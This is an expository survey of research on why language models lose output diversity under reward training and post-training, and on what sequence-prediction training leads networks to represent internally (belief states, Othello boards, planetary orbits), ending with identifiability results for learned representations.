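A model can give every answer a nonzero probability and still lack variety in practice. At $\beta = 0.001$, the probability of apple in the pie example is about $6 \times 10^{-44}$, so in practice the model will never suggest it. A more useful test of variety is how often two independent answers match. They match 46% of the time for the reference model and 62.5% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$, although all three fruits are still possible.

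A strong enough penalty preserves the variety of the reference model. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum is almost identical to the reference model, but the reward then has almost no effect. No setting of the objective strongly favours good outputs over bad ones while remaining insensitive to small differences among the good ones.

### Changing the reward to keep several good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards to make the optimum more varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good output and picks as an anchor $z$ the good output that is most likely under the reference model. Every other good output then gets the reward

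$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good outputs have the same probability. The change in reward can be small. If only pear and quince count as good and $\beta$ is 0.1, raising quince's reward from 1.0 to 1.11 makes the two equally likely.

In the simplest test, a language model with 3 billion parameters had to give a random number, either 1 or 2, and received the same reward for both. Under ordinary training, in all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already gave more often. With MARA, the model gave the two numbers about equally often in many runs.

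The next test used a smaller model and open-ended creative requests. The better of two versions of MARA scored 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, against 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard methods. That version also gave 4.6 functionally distinct answers per request, compared with 4.0 for the original model and 3.9 to 4.0 for the standard methods. But its answers differed less in meaning on average than the original model's (0.193 against 0.220), so MARA did not recover all the variety that training had removed.

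For language models that design molecules, MARA increased the number of unique high-reward molecules by about 4% at one quality threshold and 11–12% at a stricter one. Some of these gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and the molecules were not clearly more diverse in structure.

### Collapse on the way to the optimum

The experiment with 1 and 2 is hard to explain by the optimum alone. When the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that ends with the model giving only 1 therefore matches the optimum only if the original model almost never gave 2, and a run that ends with only 2 reverses the original model's preference for 1, which the optimum would keep. Something in training must narrow the outputs further.

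Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, where training follows the gradient of the average reward. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the current average. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

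Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability, so common outcomes grow faster. Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and earn a reward of 1, while all other answers are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.5. Their updates are 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good.

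Sinha and colleagues claim that the expected-reward objective itself makes collapse inevitable, but their equation supports a narrower conclusion. If the two best answers have equal rewards, every mixture of them gives the same average reward, so the objective does not favour a model that gives only one of them. The narrowing comes from how gradient ascent approaches the maximum. This narrowing slows as training succeeds, because the advantage of each best answer equals the shrinking share of wrong answers.

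They also say that the equation holds with a KL penalty, but the penalty adds a term to the gradient that pulls equally rewarded answers back towards their ratio in the reference model. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that the penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. On this reading, their account is compatible with GX-Chen's, since a weak penalty can both leave a poor optimum and do little to correct an uneven path towards it.

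Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards, so an answer with half the reward of another appears half as often. This changes the learning rule more than the objective, because the average of $R(y)/\pi(y)$ over the model's outputs is the sum of all the rewards, whatever probabilities the model assigns. The method works only because training treats the divisor as a constant.

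In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the standard method, GRPO, put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for varied choices. The corrected version covered all four and cut the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead attribute collapse to the order of the distributions in the KL divergence, since reward training implicitly minimises KL(model || target), which penalises a model only lightly for omitting some of the target's outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the order matters much less for a model flexible enough to match its target, because both divergences are zero when the model matches the target. Li and colleagues' own derivation supports this. They say that without a bonus for variety,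 the target becomes a single best output, and a model that matched it would collapse under either order.

DMPO adds a term that pushes the model's relative probabilities for a group of sampled answers towards a broader target based on their rewards. It raised solution quality on a set of hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%. The term uses a squared error instead of a KL divergence, so the gain may come from the broader target rather than the order of the divergence.

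### Where language models lose variety

Companies usually fine-tune a language model in several stages, known together as post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers with the cross-entropy loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better, and is designed to reach the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the model generates itself.

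In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity at each stage in Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned from 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages. The table gives changes as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

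| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning reduced diversity the least on average, although the Think version was trained without a KL penalty at this stage. It still caused substantial losses on particular tasks, such as school mathematics problems, where it removed a further 37% of the original diversity from the Instruct version.

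The high figure for RL-Zero partly reflects how little training changed the model. Its rewards did not cover creative writing, and judges preferred its stories to the original model's only about half the time. They preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the original's more than 97% of the time, though those stories were much more like one another.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. About 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. They also found that a model can vary its words while repeating its ideas. In the Think version's stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

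The training stage that makes output repetitive differs between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Such a habit can arise without a flaw in the objective, because a model trained on repetitive stories lowers its loss by writing repetitive stories.

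### Supervised fine-tuning can err in either direction

Cross-entropy training on a varied data set should produce a varied model, and with enough data it does. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026), Skobelev, Fithian and Han measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. They divided the model's probability by the probability for the people it was meant to imitate, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

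They proved that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})}$. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, for example, the probabilities differ by no more than 0.1. A model close to the cross-entropy optimum on the whole target population therefore cannot be badly collapsed. With limited data, a model's output can be either too varied or not varied enough. Random differences between training runs make output less varied on average, but a model that starts with its probability widely spread can remain too varied.

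Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small language models and three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Early in fine-tuning, however, the model that started closest to the human level became more uniform on one survey, and its ratio rose to 2.22 before coming back down. In a second test, on programming problems, two models began with more varied solutions than human programmers and two with less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

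These results are consistent with the large loss of diversity in Olmo 3. Skobelev and colleagues trained on answers from thousands of people, while the Think version of Olmo 3 learned from the solutions of two models, so even a perfect imitation of those solutions would be narrow.

### Preferences for typical answers

Skobelev and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found a "typicality bias" in human preferences: among equally correct answers, annotators tend to choose the one an untuned language model gives a higher probability. A reward model that perfectly predicts the annotators' choices reproduces this bias, so more data does not remove it.

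Suppose all correct answers deserve the same reward, but each also gets a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for being typical. The optimal probability of each answer is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha = \beta$, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. If $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$, the first answer becomes over 2,000 times as likely as the second. The equal-reward result, that ratios stay the same, is therefore unreliable when people supply the rewards.

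Preference training can also narrow the views a model expresses. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three language models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values, always favouring one side, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, and this effect grew as the researchers weakened the penalty for diverging from the original model.

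In most failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view; few were refusals. Further training on just that identification task restored much of the ability and left the models' default views mostly unchanged. So a model can have a dominant default answer and still be able to give others, and developers can treat the two problems separately.

### Remedies in the data, the objective and the prompt

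Some remedies change the comparisons used for training. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes two. DivPO considers variety when choosing which answers to prefer, and a modified form of DPO allows ties between similarly good answers, whereas ordinary DPO must prefer one. *PRISM* (2026) cautions that adding more correct solutions to the training data is not enough if training still concentrates on one of them. The remedies it lists for reinforcement learning include rewards for rare results and for answers that differ in meaning.

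Other methods do not change the trained model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models, when asked to pick evenly among several options, gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some questions, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as another, so the usual practice of sampling more randomly could not even them out.

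Verbalized sampling avoids mode collapse by asking the model to write out a distribution over possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities. The method depends on the model still being able to produce the less common answers, and on the probabilities it writes being sensible.

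Dierking and colleagues instead put the desired variety into the objective. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear in answers to a contested question, and training maximises the reward while keeping the model close to those proportions. In theory, the optimum changes how often each perspective appears, but within each perspective the answers are distributed as in the usual reward-based optimum. Small reward differences can therefore no longer eliminate a perspective, though they can still narrow how the model expresses it.

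## What predicting a sequence makes a model track

To predict the next token well, a model often has to track something that is neither labeled in the data nor specified in the loss. Experiments on small, fully understood processes show that trained networks do this, but also that a network can predict accurately while tracking something other than what researchers expected.

### A coin of unknown bias

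Suppose each training sequence records the flips of one coin. Half the coins are fair, half land heads 90% of the time, and nothing in the data says which is which. The best prediction for the next flip depends on how likely the coin is to be biased, given the flips so far. The sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 with a biased coin and 0.5³ = 0.125 with a fair one, so by Bayes' rule

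$$P(\text{biased} \mid \text{HHT}) = \frac{0.081}{0.081 + 0.125} \approx 0.39$$

The chance of heads on the next flip is then 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.66.

| Flips so far | Chance that the coin is biased | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| heads | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.39 | 0.66 |

If a model ignores the earlier flips, its best prediction is a 0.7 probability of heads every time, which gives a loss of 0.611 nats per flip. A model that updates as in the table approaches a loss of 0.509 nats per flip on long sequences. A model can therefore reach a lower loss if its outputs depend on the chance that the coin is biased, although training never compares that chance with a target.

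The model could store 0.39 itself, or it could store the numbers of heads and tails, from which 0.39 follows. It could also store the chance of heads next, which is always 0.5 plus 0.4 times the chance that the coin is biased. All three give the same predictions and so the same loss.

### Predicted geometry in a small transformer

The coin's bias never changes, but a hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The term comes from probability theory and does not imply that a network believes anything.

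*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, with one token matched to each state. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. The resulting state then emits its own token 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time.

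Let $\eta$ be the current belief state, written as a row of three probabilities. Let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $x$. After token $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Starting from a third for each state, the letter A changes the belief to 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If B comes next, it becomes 36%, 59% and 5%. With the letters in the opposite order, the first two figures swap, so counting letters is no longer enough.

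Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted one inside it. Long sequences apply many such maps, and the points they can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. If a network tracks belief states, its activity might contain this fractal.

To find out, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences using ordinary next-token prediction. Each layer's activity at each token is a list of 64 numbers. They used linear regression to estimate the three belief probabilities as weighted sums of the last layer's 64 numbers, and the estimates reproduced the fractal in detail. The regression still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression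 put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not create fractals out of arbitrary activity.

However, in Mess3 the belief state can be computed from the next-letter probabilities with a linear formula, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. The fractal could therefore be just a linear transformation of the probabilities that the loss scores directly.

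### Information beyond the next token

A second process avoids this problem. It repeats a three-bit cycle in which the first two bits are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows where the cycle starts should give the second bit a 50% chance of being 1, regardless of the first bit. But the first bit matters one step later, because the third bit depends on both.

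If the transformer kept only what it needed to predict the next token, its activity would not separate such cases. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of belief states. These distances matched those between the true belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) much more closely than those between the next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31), so the transformer had retained information that its current prediction did not require.

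A recurrent network carries only a fixed-size summary from one token to the next and cannot recover anything the summary omits. An optimal recurrent network therefore has to retain everything about the past that helps predict any later token. A transformer can still access its earlier context, because its attention mechanism draws on the activity at all earlier tokens. It could ignore the first bit while predicting the second, then look it up for the third, so the loss alone does not determine where or when a transformer stores a belief state. Shai and colleagues accept that the argument is much less obvious for transformers and offer it as a hypothesis.

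In the three-bit process, Shai and colleagues found the full geometry only when they combined the activity of all layers. They also cite a transformer whose parameters Goldstein set by hand. It predicts the same process perfectly but does not represent belief states linearly. Accurate prediction therefore does not require the linear form they found, which must come partly from how transformers learn.

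The architecture also affects how a network computes a belief state. Bayesian updating computes each belief from the one before, but attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer transformers trained on processes of the Mess3 type in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that attention makes a separate correction for each earlier letter, and that the corrections are smaller for more distant letters. Adding such corrections for the letters A and B above would give 51%, 63% and −14%, which can't be probabilities because one is negative. In the trained transformers, attention produced a fractal of the wrong shape, which the rest of the layer then corrected.

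### Belief states in ordinary language models

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on such processes. They prompted each language model with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, and the language model's predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear regression on the activity after that point recovered the belief states of 40 processes, with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activity contained more information about the belief state than the true next-letter probabilities did.

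They then replaced the part of the activity that encoded the belief state with the values for a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied, while inserting a random belief state had no such effect. This shows that the model uses some of the information in that part of its activity, but it may use only the component that determines its prediction of the next letter. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the additional information affects later predictions.

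The models also didn't use all the information in their activity. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a rule based on only the last three to five letters. In most cases, a simple readout trained on an intermediate layer's activity predicted better than the model's own output. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for hidden Markov models in general.

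When several hidden things interact, a network may track each separately. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from two simulated agents, each responding to the other's last signal. The networks kept a belief state for each agent in a separate part of their activity. Changing one belief state shifted the predictions almost exactly as expected, although this kind of steering worked less well for some other processes. With three hidden states per agent and two possible signals, separate belief states need 7 independent numbers and a joint one needs 17. Both support the same predictions, so cross-entropy does not explain why the networks learned the more compact form.

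### Othello-GPT

In a board game, anyone who has followed every move knows the position exactly, so the belief state is the current board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) made Othello a standard test of whether a network tracks the board. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

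Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. They did not give it the board, the disc colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

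To test whether Othello-GPT represents the board, researchers trained probes to tell whether a given square was black, white or empty. Probes are small classifiers that take a network's activity as input. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, but the best probes with one extra layer were wrong on only 1.7%. On an untrained network, probes with the extra layer were wrong on about a quarter of squares, so most of what they read from Othello-GPT came from its training.

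A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach. Othello-GPT's predicted moves therefore depend on the activity that the probes decode.

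The linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc switches between these categories every turn, so no fixed linear formula for "black" works well. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares. Adding a direction found by these probes to the network's activity changed its representation of a square as effectively as the earlier, more complicated method did.

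Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the board does not fully explain how it finds them. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Changing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, which suggests it uses more than one method at once.

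*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared their internal states. It presents the similarities between them as more direct evidence that the models learned to represent the board, although models that had all learned the same shortcuts would also resemble one another.

### Testing what a model brings to new tasks

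A network might represent the board well enough to choose legal moves but make little use of that representation for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a method they named the inductive bias probe. The probe measures how a network generalises when it learns new tasks from very few examples, and does not examine the network's activity.

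One of their examples is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end at position 3. The probe works as follows:

1. Assign each position a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences, each labelled according to its final position.
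3. Have the network label new sequences.
4. Repeat with many random assignments, and compare the labels that the network gives to pairs of sequences.

If the network generalises by position, it should give two sequences the same label every time they end in the same place, and often give them different labels when they don't. Each comparison is scored so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The probe measures consistency rather than accuracy because a few examples may fit several labellings.

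A transformer trained to predict the walker's steps always chose legal ones. To do that reliably, it has to distinguish position 2 from position 4, because they are next to opposite ends of the line. Yet on the probe it scored only 0.48 for sequences ending in the same place and 0.68 for those ending in different places, and recurrent networks did better.

In Othello, pretraining the transformer on games did not improve either score. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on sequences leading to the same board and 0.62 on sequences leading to different boards, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer that had not been pretrained. When two different boards allowed the same legal moves, its score was 0.46, so it was more likely to treat them alike. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the board itself. Even when the output board was wrong, its legal moves were often correct.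 The researchers conclude that the networks group games more by their legal next moves than by the full board.

Pretraining still taught the networks something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time with pretraining and 75.4% without. Pretraining also helped on two other board-based tasks. The Othello probe used only the first ten moves of games, and only openings that rearranged the same moves. The results are compatible with those of Li and Nanda, because the board can be represented in a network's activity and affect its moves even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning an arbitrary new labelling from 100 examples.

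### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In their main example, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict planetary orbits also learns anything like Newton's law. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The network read the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it is.

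The inductive bias probe used 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine future motion in Newton's theory. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers when these quantities were very different and different answers when the quantities were similar.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star. According to Newton, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. After further fine-tuning on a larger set of systems, Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, on its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different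 formulas, all of them nonsensical:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\!\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

As a check, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions then found the correct law in all five samples.

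Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because a search for a formula that fits very inaccurate predictions may return something different each time even if the network used no law at all. The poor force predictions are stronger evidence. They show that learning to predict orbits did not give the network a general understanding of force that it could apply after a little fine-tuning.

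Predicting orbits also does little to make a network track every quantity in Newton's law. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but the resulting formula, $m_1/e^{r}$, was still wrong.

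Three chatbots from 2025 also had to estimate a planet's missing force values, given its positions and 10 of the 450 values. Most of the estimates were poor, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to how the network received its data in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of 768 numbers, initially random. At the start of training, the lists for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for distant bins. Liu and colleagues found that in the trained network, the best linear readout of a bin's position had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. Without an accurate representation of position, the network could hardly learn a force that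 depends on distance.

Using fewer bins gave better maps but made positions less precise. The alternative was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it on squared error. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors fed into later predictions and grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size they tried.

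Even so, the network did not represent forces accurately until they changed its context length, the number of past positions it could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\, \Delta t^2$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\vec a_t$ is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path, and gravity determines by how much. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to calculate something like the force. One that sees 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

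Linear probes for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse supported this account:

| Context length | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

At intermediate lengths, the networks became steadily more ellipse-like as the context grew.

Both networks used the same kind of data and the same loss, so what they tracked depended on how much of the past the architecture gave them as input. The loss still favoured the network with the longer context, which made smaller errors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. The force-like states appeared when the researchers shortened the context, which made predictions less accurate. The change from bins to ordinary numbers is harder to interpret because it also changed the objective, from cross-entropy to squared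 error.

The contrast between Kepler and Newton is also a matter of degree, since an $R^2$ of about 0.9 means that each network's activity still contained much information about the other's quantities. These experiments were simpler than the original ones because all the stars had the same mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues showed that the short-context network represents this force, but they did not show that it would apply the force to new tasks, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

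Other work also suggests that the architecture matters. Vafa and colleagues cite a study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a different kind of network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Liu and colleagues needed much weaker assumptions. The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the correct law as impossible to learn without those assumptions, but that claim is too strong because the experiments cover only a few training set-ups and very simple orbits.

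In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu replies to Vafa and colleagues that the transformer did learn a model of the world, but it was Kepler's instead of Newton's. On this view, a model can be valid without being Newtonian, just as people can predict where a ball will land without calculating forces. This is a reasonable defense of the long-context network, but not of the original one. The evidence for ellipses comes from networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, whereas the original network had only a distorted map of positions.

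The blog post also presents Kepler's model more favorably than the conference version, which treats Newton's as the correct one. Both methods work when every path is an ellipse, so orbit prediction alone cannot show which is better. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting ellipses fails. A network that fitted ellipses to three bodies of similar mass would make large errors, which the training objective would penalize.

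## Equal scores with different internal representations

Two models with the same cross-entropy loss could compute their output probabilities in different ways. In a large class of models that includes most language models, two models with identical probabilities must have closely related final layers, but this isn't guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly identical. Some latent-variable models can reach their best possible score without using the latent variable. Separately trained networks still often resemble one another, though researchers disagree about how much.

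### Identical predictions and the final layer

Two models can have the same loss and make different predictions, for example if one is better at poetry and the other at code. But only one distribution minimizes cross-entropy, so any two models that reach the minimum make the same predictions. Identifiability theory studies what else such models must have in common.

Most language models compute their predictions in the same way. The network turns the context $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, $f(x)$, which is its final-layer representation. Each token $y$ has its own list of $M$ numbers, $g(y)$. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two lists, and the probabilities are

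$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

If $f(x) = (1, 2)$ and $g(y) = (3, 1)$, the score is $3 + 2 = 5$. Suppose we halve the first number and double the second in every context's list, then double the first and halve the second in every token's list. The lists become $(0.5, 4)$ and $(6, 0.5)$, and the score is still $3 + 2 = 5$. Every other score also stays the same, so the two models have the same loss.

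Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that changes of this kind are the only ones possible. If two such models give every token the same probability in every context, then $f'(x) = A f(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for all contexts. The proof compares two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, which leaves

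$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big)\cdot f(x)$$

The left-hand side is the same for both models, so the right-hand side must be too. Taking $M$ pairs of tokens gives $M$ equations. In matrix form, they are $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$, where each column of $L$ and $L'$ is the difference between the lists of the two tokens in a pair. If both matrices are invertible, then $f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x)$, and the matrix multiplying $f(x)$ does not depend on the context.

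The matrices are invertible only if the differences between tokens point in $M$ independent directions, which takes at least $M + 1$ tokens. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. GPT-2, an early large language model, meets it easily because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in its final layer. The small transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on three letters fails it, since three letters give only two independent differences and the model's predictions therefore leave 62 of its 64 dimensions unconstrained.

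If an invertible linear map relates two models' representations, a linear probe can read the same information from both. For example, if a weighted sum of one model's activity gives the chance of rain, some weighted sum of the other's does too. But the map can change the distances between contexts. Suppose one model represents three contexts as $(0, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$, so the third is the nearest neighbour of the first. Halving the first coordinate and doubling the second gives $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, which makes the second context the nearest neighbour instead. Two models can therefore make identical predictions but differ in which contexts are close together.

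### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when two models' predictions are nearly identical, their representations need not be close to linearly related.

A simplified version of their construction uses two classifiers that sort pictures into cats, dogs, cars and ships. In each classifier, every label $y$ has a vector $g(y)$ of length $\rho$, and neighbouring vectors are a quarter turn apart. The classifier represents a picture as a point on a circle of radius 1, in the same direction as the vector for its label. The order around the circle is cat, dog, car, ship in classifier A and cat, car, dog, ship in classifier B.

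For a picture of a cat, both classifiers give "cat" a score of $\rho$ and "ship" a score of 0. Classifier A gives "dog" 0 and "car" $-\rho$, while B gives "car" 0 and "dog" $-\rho$. They always assign the same probability to the right label, so their losses are equal. Their predictions differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels, and less and less probability remains as the arrows grow:

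| $\rho$ | Probability of the right label | Loss of each classifier (nats) | KL divergence between them (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.097 | 0.129 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.00001 | 0.00007 |

The points that represent the pictures stay fixed. In classifier A, cats and cars are at opposite points of the circle, and any linear map sends opposite points to opposite points. In classifier B, they are a quarter turn apart, so no linear map takes A's points to B's. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models like this, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18. A correlation measure that equals 1 for linearly related representations stayed at about 0.001.

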